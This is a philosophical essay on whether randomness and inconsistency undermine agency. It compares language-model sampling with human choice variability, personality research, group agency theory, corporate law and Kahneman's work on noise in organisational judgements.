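### When an agent has reason to randomise

In the game of matching pennies, Ann and Ben each show one side of a coin at the same moment. Ann wins $1 from Ben if the sides match, and Ben wins $1 from Ann if they differ. If Ann shows heads with probability $p$ and Ben with probability $q$, her average winnings per round are

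$$V = (2p-1)(2q-1)$$

Suppose Ann shows heads 70% of the time. Once Ben notices, he can show tails every time, and she loses 40 cents a round on average (0.4 × −1). If she shows heads half the time, the first bracket is zero and Ben can't gain on average, whatever he does. Likewise, Ann can't gain if Ben shows heads half the time. The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, is for both to play each side half the time.

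Ann needs to be unpredictable as well as show heads half the time. If she strictly alternates between heads and tails, she gets the proportion right, but Ben will win every round once he sees the pattern. The simplest way to be unpredictable is to toss her coin and show whatever comes up.

If we replayed one of Ann's rounds a thousand times with a truly random coin, she would show heads about 500 times. These results would look much like Alice's, but nobody would think that Ann had lost control of her game. In every replay she follows the coin so that Ben can't predict her. She chose the procedure that produced the result, though not the result itself, and she can drop the procedure when the game ends.

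Suppose that Ann has a tremor that turns her coin over at random. She would do equally well against Ben, but she would not have chosen the randomness, and the tremor would also make her spill her tea. A language model's ordinary sampling is more like the tremor. The operator usually sets the temperature, and the same setting may apply to refunds, where randomness is harmful, and to jokes, where it is useful.

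A language model agent can also do something closer to tossing a coin. If fraudsters have learned which claims the shop checks, the support agent might use a random number generator to select one claim in ten for inspection, and record that its purpose was to keep the checks unpredictable. In an intermediate case, developers could train a model to play matching pennies until it gave heads and tails equal scores. Sampling would then serve the model's goal in the game, but we would have less reason to say the model had chosen to randomise unless it changed its play when the rules changed.

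### Whether sampling takes agency away

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be morally responsible for what they do:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can have commitments and answer for them.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
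4. Language models have neither of the things that step 2 requires.
5. So language models are not morally responsible.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake. When a person thinks there is a dog in the yard, her thought means something to her, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality. Someone who makes a promise can later recognise that she has kept or broken it, whereas a person who hurts someone during an epileptic seizure has not committed herself to anything.

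Keshet defends step 4 by arguing that models learn statistical relations among words without contact with what the words refer to, and that they have no point of view from which to endorse or disown an output. Sampling doesn't change this, because drawing from a set of probabilities doesn't involve weighing alternatives or committing to the result. Keshet says the same of models that write out their reasoning, since a model may generate several answers and pick the most frequent one without endorsing it as its own conclusion.

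Keshet's claim that training uses human text and involves no sampling is out of date, because it describes only the first stage of training for current models. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model samples its own answers and training makes the ones that earn rewards more likely. Imitation of human text is therefore not the only thing that shapes a model's words, though this doesn't show that the words mean anything to the model.

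Keshet answers four objections, including one from interpretationists and one from functionalists. Keshet tells interpretationists that beliefs don't become meaningful to a system just because it is useful to attribute them to it. Functionalists, who think that mental states are defined by their causal roles, may say that the right organisation is enough. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't establish meaning or ownership. But functionalists usually also care about what happens between the inputs and outputs.

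Keshet concedes to compatibilists that free will doesn't require indeterminism, but says that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern a model's behaviour. Keshet draws this contrast too quickly, since learned correlations might be the means by which a system responds to reasons. The last objection is that models produce sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet answers that a model may defend keeping promises in one context and breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. This claim is partly empirical, and researchers could test it by showing a model both answers.

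None of this shows that sampling removes agency. If Keshet is right, a model lacks commitments at temperature 0 just as much as at temperature 1, so sampling can't be the reason it lacks them. The argument shows at most that sampling doesn't supply them. It is also about moral responsibility, which requires more than agency in the sense of pursuing goals. A cat chasing a mouse is pursuing a goal, even though it has made no commitments that it could answer for.

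### The case for functional free will

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about language models that have memory, planning and a way to carry out their plans. He holds that free will requires intentional agency, genuine alternatives and control over one's actions, and that such agents meet all three conditions. He calls this functional free will, which, according to ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, leaves open whether anyone is "truly free". His two cases are a fictional military drone and Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and is described in The Debrief's *Does 'Minecraft' Have Free Will?*. Voyager sets itself tasks and writes code to carry them out, though its designers gave it the overall aim of exploring and discovering new things.

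The three conditions come from List, who explains how a computer running a deterministic program could have alternatives. A full description of every operation in the machine may allow only one next step. A description of its goals and beliefs leaves out most of those details, so it may be compatible with several next steps. List thinks the second description is the relevant one if it explains the system's behaviour better. A simple chess program doesn't qualify, because we can explain its moves just as well without treating it as an agent.

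Martela and Keshet therefore disagree about whether a system's goals must mean something to the system itself, not about whether randomness creates freedom. List says that we should not expect a free system's algorithms to be indeterministic.

Under List's account of control, sampling can even count against a system. An intention controls an action if the agent would not have acted without the intention, and would also have acted in similar circumstances with it. Suppose the support agent has settled on paying in all ten runs, but sampling produces three refusals. It fails the second requirement in those three runs, so its control is imperfect. If it had instead settled on refusing in those runs, its control over the action may be intact, with chance having come in before it settled. Sampling doesn't turn an agent into a non-agent in either case, but in the first it makes the agent less able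 to do what it intends.

### Whether a fixed random seed matters

The pseudo-random generator that Hydari and Iqbal describe has a starting state set by a number called the seed. The ten refund runs did not restore that state, so they were not replays in van Inwagen's sense. If we also restored it, under the same computing conditions, the agent would make the same decision in all of a thousand replays.

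A libertarian may conclude that the agent never had more than one option open to it. Its operators could replace the generator with a truly random source, such as radioactive decay, but this would only give the agent a version of the device in Alice's head.

A compatibilist has less reason to care whether the draw is random or fixed by a seed. Suppose the agent approves a customer's refund for a lamp if a single draw gives a number below 0.7. With a seed that gives 0.65, it approves this request every time, and with a seed that gives 0.75, it refuses every time. In both cases the decision still depends on a number that has nothing to do with the lamp.

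Seeds are more useful for testing whether reasons affect the agent's decisions. We could run the agent with 100 seeds on a request about a broken lamp, then with the same seeds on a request that differs only in saying the lamp works. If it approves 70 requests in each set, the state of the lamp has no effect on its approval rate. If it approves 95 in the first set and 5 in the second, the state of the lamp decides most cases, and chance affects only a few.

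## How much people vary, and what observers make of variation

Researchers can't restart a person from a saved state, as they can a language model. When they repeat a question, the person may remember the first answer or be in a different mood. Studies of people therefore can't separate chance from circumstances as cleanly as rerunning a model with a new seed can. But they do show how much inconsistency we already accept in beings that everyone counts as agents.

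### Asking the same question again

When economists ask people to choose between the same two lotteries more than once, it is not unusual for 15% to 30% of answers to change. In a 1969 experiment, Amos Tversky gave people ten pairs of gambles 20 times each, with other questions in between, and many of them gave different answers to the same question (described in Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015, *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*).

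Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, put 100 choices to their subjects on two occasions. They used the answers to compare expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability, with several more complicated theories. For many subjects, they could not establish that several of these theories were better than expected utility theory. Such comparisons are difficult when people change their answers, because an answer that seems to contradict a theory may be one the person would not give again.

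Agranov and Ortoleva wanted to know why people switch. They gave 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, ten questions, each a choice between two lotteries that paid according to the roll of a simulated four-sided die. Some questions were easy, such as a choice between a guaranteed $4.25 and a lottery that paid 80 cents or less on three of the four faces. In the hard questions, each lottery was attractive in its own way. In one of them, the first lottery paid $1.90 on three faces and $3.85 on the fourth, and the second paid 80 cents on two faces and $4.70 on the other two.

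The students answered each question three times in the same form, with other questions in between and no warning that any would repeat. Across all questions, 90% of the students changed at least one answer. Between 39% and 51% changed their answer on any one hard question, but at most 6% did on any question with a clearly better option. The gap in expected value between the two lotteries explained little of this difference, so the students were not simply switching between options of equal worth.

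Later in the session, Agranov and Ortoleva asked seven of the questions three times in a row, and told the students in advance. No student could have forgotten the previous answer, yet 71% gave different answers to at least one question. When the researchers asked only one hard question, at ten times the stakes, half the participants changed their answer.

Of the students who gave different answers when the same question was repeated in a row, 79% said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, usually to hedge or diversify. This is an odd strategy, because only one randomly selected round counted for payment, so choosing each lottery some of the time amounted to letting chance pick one. According to expected utility theory, a random mixture of two lotteries is never better than the better of the two. But 29% of the students also paid a small fee at least once to have a computer flip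 a coin for them, which supports what they said about their motives.

Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the switching was deliberate. They acknowledge that this conclusion depends on a person's tastes staying the same between repetitions. The students also gave their explanations after choosing, so they may have invented some of them to make sense of their choices.

Similar behaviour occurs outside the laboratory. Agranov and Ortoleva describe research on German university admissions, in which applicants submit several rankings of universities at the same time and only one counts. A significant fraction submit conflicting rankings, even when they have no strategic reason to. In a later overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), they report that the desire to randomise in one kind of decision is correlated with the desire to randomise in others.

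If our support agent, with its seven approvals and three refusals, approves with probability 0.7, the chance that three runs all agree is 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37, so three runs would give mixed answers 63% of the time. That is somewhat more erratic than the students were on a hard question and far more erratic than on an easy one. A human clerk might also waver if the customer's claim is borderline, but if the lamp is plainly broken and the shop's policy plainly covers it, the agent is giving mixed answers to an easy question, which these students almost never did.

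### Putting the same problem in different words

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) is the best-known study of how wording affects human decisions. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. In one version, the first programme would save 200 people, and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the 152 people who read this version, 72% chose the first programme.

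Another 155 people read about the same disease but were told that 400 people would die under the first programme. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the first programme. Both programmes save 200 people on average in either version, and Tversky and Kahneman call the two problems "effectively identical". They found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Many Labs, a large replication project published in 2014, also found the effect, but smaller than in the original.

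If the two groups were equally large, the difference between the versions would account for about 25% of the variance in the answers, by the method we used to separate wording from sampling. Because each person answered only once, we can't tell whether the rest comes from differences between people or from chance within each person.

For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show anyone reversing her choice. But if the two groups were alike and everyone had a fixed answer to each version, at least 50% of people (72 − 22) would choose the first programme in one version and the second in the other. Alternatively, each person might choose partly at random, with a 72% chance of picking the first programme in one version and a 22% chance in the other. A researcher could give both versions to the same people, but those who noticed the resemblance might repeat their first answer to seem consistent.

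Wording affects choices about real money as well as imaginary lives. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described one pair of gambles in two ways and told each group that one participant in ten would play for money. One group read about a two-stage game. They had a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, where they would get either a certain $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and they had to choose between these before the game started. The other group chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. These are the same two gambles, since 80% of 25% is 20%. But 74% of the first group chose the $30 option, compared with 42% of the second.

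A third experiment comes closer to showing incoherence within one person. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions to consider together. The first was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the certain gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is better by $10 whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the combined gambles, all chose the better one.

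So most people made a pair of choices that almost anyone would reject after adding up the results. They preferred more money to less but failed to apply that preference to two decisions at once, so we don't conclude that they lacked preferences about money.

Defenders of human rationality can object that the two wordings of the disease problem differ slightly in meaning. "200 people will be saved" doesn't specify what happens to the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean that at least 200 will survive. Researchers who reword prompts for a language model face the same difficulty, and have to check that the two wordings mean the same thing before calling a change of answer a failure.

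### Watching the same person in different situations

People also behave differently when their circumstances change. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May studied how schoolchildren behaved when they could deceive. Walter Mischel included this work in a 1968 review of studies that correlated people's behaviour in one situation with their behaviour in another. Mischel consistently found correlations no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4, according to the psychologist William Fleeson in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*.

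To see how weak a correlation of 0.3 is, suppose that half the children in a school cheat on a spelling test and half cheat at a game. A child who cheated on the test then has a 65% chance of cheating at the game, and a child who didn't has a 35% chance. Knowing who cheated on the test helps predict who will cheat at the game, but it would be a mistake to divide the school into cheats and honest children.

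Many psychologists concluded that traits such as honesty and extraversion do not exist. Others replied that a single act is a poor measure of a trait, much as a single exam question is a poor measure of how much history someone knows. To settle the matter, researchers had to observe the same people many times.

### From hour to hour and from week to week

Fleeson measured how much each person's behaviour varies in three studies, published in 2001 as *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality: Traits as Density Distributions of States*. He treated a person's behaviour at a given moment as a state, described in the same terms as a trait. For example, someone who is usually quiet may be very extraverted for an hour at a party. Over several weeks, a person's states form a distribution that shows how often she acts at each level of a trait such as extraversion.

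In *An Intraindividual Process Approach to the Relationship Between Extraversion and Positive Affect*, Fleeson, Malanos and Achille describe a study in which 46 students carried hand-held computers for 13 days. Every three hours from noon to midnight, the students rated how they had been acting during the previous hour. The researchers excluded the four students who provided fewer than 20 valid reports.

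Fleeson studied five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. A typical person's behaviour covered nearly the whole of a 1-to-7 scale for every trait. It varied more from one occasion to another than people's averages differed from each other, and about as much as the person's emotions did. If we know only that someone is an extravert, we can't say with much confidence how she is acting right now.

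But when Fleeson compared each person's average in one week with their average in another, the two were almost the same, with a correlation across people of typically around 0.9. Someone who was on average a little more talkative than her friends in the first week was very likely to be a little more talkative than them in the second.

The two results are compatible because momentary ups and downs mostly cancel out in an average. Let $\rho$ be the share of the variance in single reports that comes from lasting differences between people. If the fluctuations are independent and nobody's typical level changes, then the correlation between two averages of $n$ reports each is

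$$r_n = \frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.2, two single reports correlate at only 0.20. The averages of two days with five reports each correlate at 0.56, and the averages of two weeks with 35 reports each correlate at 0.90.

Values of $\rho$ vary across later studies. They ranged from 0.16 for extraversion to 0.26 for neuroticism and agreeableness in *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality*, which followed over 900 people for six days. Values for behaviour ranged from 0.31 to 0.55 in *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, so the older people in that study were more distinct from one another. Their weekly averages were also very stable.

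These are mostly self-reports, so some of the variability may only reflect how much of any rating scale a person tends to use. To test this, Anvari, Rensing and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality*, had 399 people also rate features of images over seven days. If a habit of using the whole scale explained the variability, people with variable personality ratings should have given variable image ratings too, but only one of the ten correlations was significant. Outside observers see similar variation. In a study of 97 people who each attended 20 hour-long laboratory sessions, most of the variability in observers' ratings was within each person.

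### Whether a stable distribution is what an agent keeps

Fleeson's results suggest that a person's character consists partly of a stable distribution of behaviour. An extravert has to be talkative more often than most people, but not at every moment. On this view, we should ask whether the proportions of an agent's different responses stay the same, since even people don't respond the same way every time.

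The support agent does well by this standard. With its weights, prompt and temperature fixed, its approval rate stays at 70% however many times we run it. A person's rate on a repeated question could drift as she grew tired or thought it over.

A loaded die that comes up six 70% of the time also has a stable distribution, but nobody thinks it is an agent. So a stable distribution can be part of what an agent keeps, but it isn't enough to make something an agent. The theories of agency we have considered require more, such as goals that explain the distribution.

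The comparison with Fleeson's students is also inexact, because the students' situations changed from hour to hour. They went to classes and parties, and their distributions included their reactions to these. The equivalent for the support agent would be its behaviour across a normal week of customers, with their different complaints and ways of writing. Developers could compare one week's distribution with the next if the mix of customers stayed roughly the same.

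The distribution of a person's behaviour can change. Someone who becomes withdrawn after a bereavement may behave very differently on average a year later, and she is still the same woman. The distribution is therefore another attribute, though a more lasting one than any single act, and it isn't what makes her the same person over time.

### If-then patterns

An average can also hide the most consistent thing about someone. Suppose one child reacts aggressively 60% of the time when other children tease him and 10% of the time when an adult warns him, while another child has the opposite pattern. If teasing and warnings are equally common, both are aggressive 35% of the time. Someone who looked only at the averages would think the boys had the same temperament.

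Mischel went on to argue that personality consists largely of if-then patterns like these. In 1994, Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright reported such patterns among children at a summer camp. Apparent inconsistency across situations may be a steady tendency to respond differently to different situations. Fleeson calls this position interactionism, and thinks psychologists need it as well as traits, because traits alone can't explain why someone acts differently at a party and in a seminar.

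His own data from the 2001 studies support this. Extraversion varied more in people who reacted more strongly to situational cues, such as the time of day or the number of people present. How much a person varied was also a fairly stable trait. But according to Anvari and colleagues, people's own reports of how variable they are agree too poorly with measured variability to replace it.

People can also change how they act when someone tells them to. In an experiment, Fleeson and colleagues told students to act either extraverted or introverted during a ten-minute discussion. The students reported feeling happier when they acted extraverted. The instruction affected their feelings as well as their manner, but we would still consider each student the same person. An operator's instructions might similarly change several things about a support agent at once.

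If-then patterns make it easier to defend a language model agent whose behaviour depends on its prompt. An agent that approves claims with a photograph and questions claims without one has a stable pattern, although its decisions vary. The defence is weaker when the behaviour depends on something that shouldn't matter. Giving refunds to polite customers but not to curt ones is just as stable a pattern, but it is a bad rule for a shop. Neither if-then patterns nor fragmentation can explain the seven approvals and three refusals.

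### Whether situations undermine agency or only character

Philosophers disagree about what such findings imply. Much of the debate concerns an experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973), who asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man working with the researchers, who sat slumped in a doorway. Students who believed they were late stopped to help much less often than those who believed they had time to spare. Some were going to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no clear difference.

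John Doris argued in *Lack of Character* (2002) that results like this one are evidence against robust traits. We ordinarily expect a compassionate person to help in a wide range of circumstances, and not to be stopped by something as minor as being late. Doris thinks most people have narrower traits at best, such as a tendency to help when they are not in a hurry. His claim is about character and doesn't deny that people are agents. A student who hurried past the man was still pursuing the goal of giving his talk on time.

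The experiment has the same limitation as the disease problem, because Darley and Batson saw each student pass the man only once. They did not see anyone help on one day and hurry past on another. A defender of traits can accept that lateness affects everyone and still hold that some students would help more often than others over a year. Fleeson's weekly averages make this reply plausible, although acting agreeably in daily life is not the same as helping a stranger when it requires some sacrifice.

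Others have asked whether situations threaten something more basic than character. Dana Nelkin (2005) suggests that the situations in these experiments could make people less responsible for what they do only by affecting their ability to act for good reasons. Whether the students' ability was affected depends on why they failed to stop. If a student noticed that the man might be ill and decided that his talk was more important, he responded to a reason, though perhaps a bad one. If hurrying kept him from noticing that the man might be ill, he had less opportunity to respond to the man's need.

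Manuel Vargas (2013) argues that a person's ability to respond to reasons can be good in some circumstances and poor in others. Someone who makes sensible decisions at work might be much worse at resisting a crowd. So a situation can reduce someone's responsibility for a particular act without showing that she was never a responsible agent.

Doris later took up the threat to agency in *Talking to Our Selves* (2015), which discusses cases in which the causes of someone's behaviour are not things she would accept as reasons for it. Framing effects are a good example, since few people would defend their choice of health programme by saying that the leaflet described it in terms of lives saved. If this happens often, we can't assume that people act on the reasons they give. Doris still thinks that people can be agents, because their behaviour can express their values even when they understand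 its causes poorly, and because other people help them to correct themselves.

On all of these philosophers' accounts, outside influence can weaken a person's control in some cases and leave it intact in others. By the same approach, the support agent's control depends on whether it still responds to the facts about the lamp when the wording changes. If polite wording raises its approval rate from 90% to 95% for broken lamps and from 5% to 10% for working ones, its decisions still depend mostly on whether the lamp is broken. If politeness affects its decisions more than the lamp's condition does, the agent has poor control over refunds. Neither result would show that the agent has no goals.

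### When observers see an agent

Some variation makes observers more willing to see a thing as an agent. Gergely Csibra (2008) showed infants aged about six and a half months a box that moved around an obstacle to reach a target. The box varied its route slightly, but always took an efficient one. In experiments of this kind, researchers then remove the obstacle. Infants who think the box is heading for the target should expect it to go straight there, and should look longer if it makes an unnecessary detour.

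Csibra's results indicated that the infants attributed a goal to the box. Other researchers had earlier found no such response to a moving box in infants of that age, and Csibra concluded that the variation in this box's behaviour made the difference. The box reached the same end by different means, so infants apparently use a cue much like the one William James described when he compared Romeo with iron filings.

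This evidence concerns only what infants perceive, which researchers have to infer from how long the infants look. It also covers only one kind of variation. A box that sometimes went to the target and sometimes wandered off would be more like the support agent in the refund example, and Csibra's experiment gives no reason to think infants would see a goal in its movement.

The cue can also mislead, since a box has no goals of its own. Adults who watch a film of moving triangles similarly say that one is chasing another. Customers may also be more likely to see an agent in a chatbot that phrases each reply differently than in one that repeats a stock answer. If so, sampling would make software seem more like an agent without making it better at pursuing a goal.

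Other studies ask adults how much someone can change and still be the same person. In "The Essential Moral Self", Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2014) had people judge imagined changes to someone's mind. Participants thought changes in moral traits, such as becoming cruel or losing the capacity for empathy, affected a person's identity more than changes in memory or perception.

This is surprising if, as many philosophers have thought, memory is what makes someone the same person over time. It fits better with the view that the persona is the agent. Customers who judged software in the same way might accept that a support agent had forgotten their last conversation, but feel they were dealing with someone else if it began to lie to them.

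However, "a different person" is ambiguous in the way that "the same" is. A woman whose husband became callous after an accident may say he is a different person, but still expect him to pay his half of the mortgage. Strohminger and Nichols's results show which attributes people consider most important to who someone is, but they are weaker evidence about which changes would end one person's existence and begin another's.

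## How corporations remain agents while they change

A company can replace all its employees, directors and shareholders over fifty years and still owe a debt from its first year. It has no body, and its memory consists of files and what its current staff know. Philosophers who think companies are agents look mainly at how a company forms its beliefs and goals, while lawyers look at the rules that determine which acts and debts belong to it.

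### What makes a group an agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the best-known theory of group agents, which are organisations that form and act on attitudes distinct from those of their members. According to List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, any intentional agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on its surroundings in light of both. A shop meets these conditions if it has a settled view that sales are falling, a goal of raising them, and a way to act on both by lowering prices.

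List argues that if we can't explain a thing's behaviour without attributing goals to it, we have a provisional reason to think it really has them. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields for the same kind of reason. He uses this argument against treating talk of a company's intentions as shorthand for its managers' intentions. He points out that economists explain firms, and scholars of international relations explain states, with the same models of rational choice that they apply to individuals. The argument doesn't cover the pedestrians on a street, because we gain nothing by attributing goals to them as a group. It doesn't cover a strike either, because the agents there are still the individual workers.

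The members of a group agent may disagree deeply about its direction. According to List, this doesn't count against the group's agency as long as we still need to attribute goals to the group to explain what it does overall.

*The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with Michael Tomasello's experimental work on how individuals coordinate their intentions. A sceptic might also say that talk of a company's goals is only shorthand for facts about its managers, since anyone who knew enough about them could predict the company's behaviour without mentioning its goals. But this view has trouble when a company holds a position that most of its directors reject, which can happen even if they all vote honestly.

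### The discursive dilemma

Suppose the three directors of a lamp shop are deciding whether to open a second branch. They agree that the company should open it if, and only if, the company can afford it (P) and there are enough customers nearby (Q). One director accepts both claims, another accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q.

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
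| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every director is consistent, but by majority vote the company accepts that it can afford a new branch (P), accepts that there are enough customers (Q), and rejects "P and Q". If a shareholder asked why there was no new branch, the board would have to give these inconsistent judgments as its reasons. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. Pettit recognised that it was more general and called it the discursive dilemma, as Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) explain.

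Other voting rules don't solve it. List and Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no procedure can meet all of these demands:

1. It works for every combination of consistent opinions among the members.
2. It counts every member equally.
3. It applies one rule to every proposition and looks only at the members' opinions on that proposition.
4. Its results are rational. The group accepts either each proposition or its negation, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever follows from what it accepts.

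The three directors show why. Under the second and third demands, only the number of supporters can matter. P, Q and the claim that P and Q are not both true each have two supporters. If two are enough, the company accepts all three claims, which cannot all be true. If two are not enough, the company has to accept the opposite of each claim, so it rejects P and rejects Q but accepts that both are true, which is also a contradiction.

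A company can therefore guarantee consistency only by giving up one of the other demands. If it uses a premise-based procedure, it gives up the third. The directors vote on P and on Q, and the company derives its answer to "P and Q" from the results without another vote. In this case it accepts both premises and opens the branch. Its views are consistent, but two of its three directors think the decision is wrong.

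With more premises, the company's decision can depart further from its directors' views. Suppose the branch also needs planning permission (R), and each director rejects a different premise. Each premise passes by two votes to one, and the company opens a branch that none of its directors thinks it should open. The company's decision is hard to describe as shorthand for what the directors believe, although a sceptic can still say that each of them intends to follow the procedure.

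The premise-based procedure also rewards insincere voting. In the original example, Director 2 could stop the branch by voting against P, which he accepts.

Alternatively, the directors could vote only on whether to open the branch. This would avoid the contradiction but leave the company with no view about money or customers to guide its next decision. List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) also describes a procedure in which members take a provisional vote, check the result against the group's earlier commitments and reconsider if the two conflict.

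A company gets its consistency largely from its procedures, which can keep working when the directors change. Software could use similar procedures, but it would face the same problem with majority voting that companies do. If a scaffold put each question separately to several runs and took the majority answer, the combined answers could contradict each other even if every run was consistent.

### How the law keeps a company the same

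A lender can check a register to find out whether the company she is dealing with now is the one she lent to in 1990. She can't establish this from the coherence of the company's views. A British company begins to exist when it is registered, and under the Companies Act 2006 a change of name does not affect its rights or obligations. If the borrower was a lamp shop that now sells software under a new name, the lender can still sue it, because the company that signed the loan still exists.

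A company also survives changes in its membership, a feature lawyers call perpetual succession. In the *Dartmouth College* case (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court counted immortality and individuality among a corporation's most important properties, because they allow a changing series of people to act as one individual. A corporation is immortal only in the sense that it doesn't die with its members. It can still cease to exist in other ways.

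A corporation's duties can outlast it. Under Delaware's corporation statute, which governs many large American companies, a company that merges into another ceases to exist separately, and its debts pass to the surviving company. If a lamp shop merged into a furniture chain, a customer who was owed a refund could claim it from the chain.

A buyer that only purchases a company's assets usually doesn't take on its debts. But American courts make exceptions, for example when the buyer is merely a continuation of the old company or when the sale defrauded its creditors. In these cases, judges consider who owns and runs the business, not just which company is registered. Under these successor liability rules, a promise can bind a company other than the one that made it. A court could therefore hold a support agent to a promise after its model changed without deciding whether it was still the same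 agent.

A company can act only through people, so the law also has to determine what the company has done. British courts used to look for the company's "directing mind and will", a phrase that Viscount Haldane introduced in a shipping case, according to Lincoln's Inn (2018). The *Meridian* case displaced this test eighty years later.

*Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995) concerned a group of people who tried in 1990 to gain control of Euro-National Corporation, a cash-rich New Zealand company, and use its assets for their own purposes. Two of them, Koo and Ng, were investment managers at another company, Meridian, and used money under its control to buy shares in Euro-National. New Zealand law required anyone with a substantial holding to disclose it as soon as they knew about it. Meridian disclosed nothing, and its board had not known about the purchase.

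The Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court of appeal, decided that Koo's knowledge counted as Meridian's. The law was meant to let the market know quickly who was buying shares. If only the board's knowledge counted, a company could avoid the duty by paying little attention to what its investment managers did.

Lord Hoffmann wrote in a judgment that there is "no such thing as the company as such", only the applicable rules. These rules vary with their purpose. He pointed out that if a company authorises an employee to drive a lorry and the employee kills someone by driving recklessly, the company is not necessarily guilty of manslaughter. In *Bilta v Nazir* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled that directors accused of using their company for fraud could not defend themselves by arguing that their wrongdoing was also the company's. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2021), most judges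 accept Hoffmann's approach, though critics find it unpredictable.

A company may therefore know something for the purposes of one law but not another. Judges have good reasons for this, but it means what the law counts as a company's knowledge is not the kind of belief that List and Pettit say must fit with its other beliefs.

### One company, different prices

Many companies don't know how much their employees' decisions differ. Daniel Kahneman studied this at a large insurance company. According to Conversable Economist (2019), the staff wrote realistic cases about financial firms that wanted insurance against fraud, and underwriters, the employees who set premiums, priced the insurance.

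Kahneman explained his measure on Freakonomics. He took two underwriters at random and divided the difference between their premiums, $a$ and $b$, by the average of the two:

$$d = \frac{|a-b|}{(a+b)/2}$$

Insurance Thought Leadership, which puts the number of underwriters at 48, gives the example of two premiums, $9,500 and $16,700. They differ by $7,200 and average $13,100, so $d$, the difference divided by the average, is 55%. *How noisy is your company* (strategy+business, 2021) gives the same figure for the median difference between underwriters. Among claims adjusters, who decide how much the company pays out, the median was 43%.

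Executives had expected about 10%, which would mean premiums such as $12,445 and $13,755. Kahneman told Issues in Science and Technology (2022) that the company had no idea it had a problem. His co-author Olivier Sibony reports in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that an investment firm gave its analysts identical data on one company and found that their valuations differed by 44% on average. These are only two firms, but both are ordinary businesses, and these judgements are central to their work.

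The quotes differ because different employees set them, but in law they all come from one company. Kahneman said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the insurer regarded its underwriters as interchangeable and assigned them to cases essentially at random. A customer's premium therefore depended partly on which underwriter they got, regardless of the risk, much as a refund may depend on which token the software samples.

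Kahneman, Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation of this kind noise, and distinguish three sources. Some underwriters charge more than others on average (level noise). Some are harsher on particular kinds of case (pattern noise). One underwriter may also price the same case differently on different days (occasion noise). Only occasion noise is variation within one person. If each underwriter prices each case only once, an audit can't separate occasion noise from pattern noise.

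Suppose one shop has ten clerks, of whom seven always approve a certain refund and three always refuse it. Another shop has ten clerks who each approve it 70% of the time. A customer who gets a random clerk has a 70% chance of a refund at either shop. But if she goes back to the same clerk with the same request, she gets the same answer every time at the first shop and 58% of the time at the second (0.7² + 0.3²). The first shop could become consistent by retraining three people, while the second would have to change how all ten decide.

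Both shops remain agents as long as their goals still explain most of what they do. List's point about disagreement doesn't quite establish this, because it concerns members who disagree about what the group should do, while the underwriters' disagreements show up in the company's own acts. A better reason to count the insurer as an agent is that the variation works against a goal it clearly has. One senior executive estimated that noise in underwriting cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year, including both customers lost to high quotes and losses on underpriced policies.

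A company can also reduce the variation once it knows about it. Sibony recommends collecting several independent judgements and averaging them. If the errors are unrelated, averaging four underwriters' premiums halves the typical error due to noise. But Kahneman says most organisations are surprised by the results of an audit and then do nothing unless someone pushes hard for change. So companies often don't use their ability to correct themselves, even though that ability might seem to distinguish them from erratic software.

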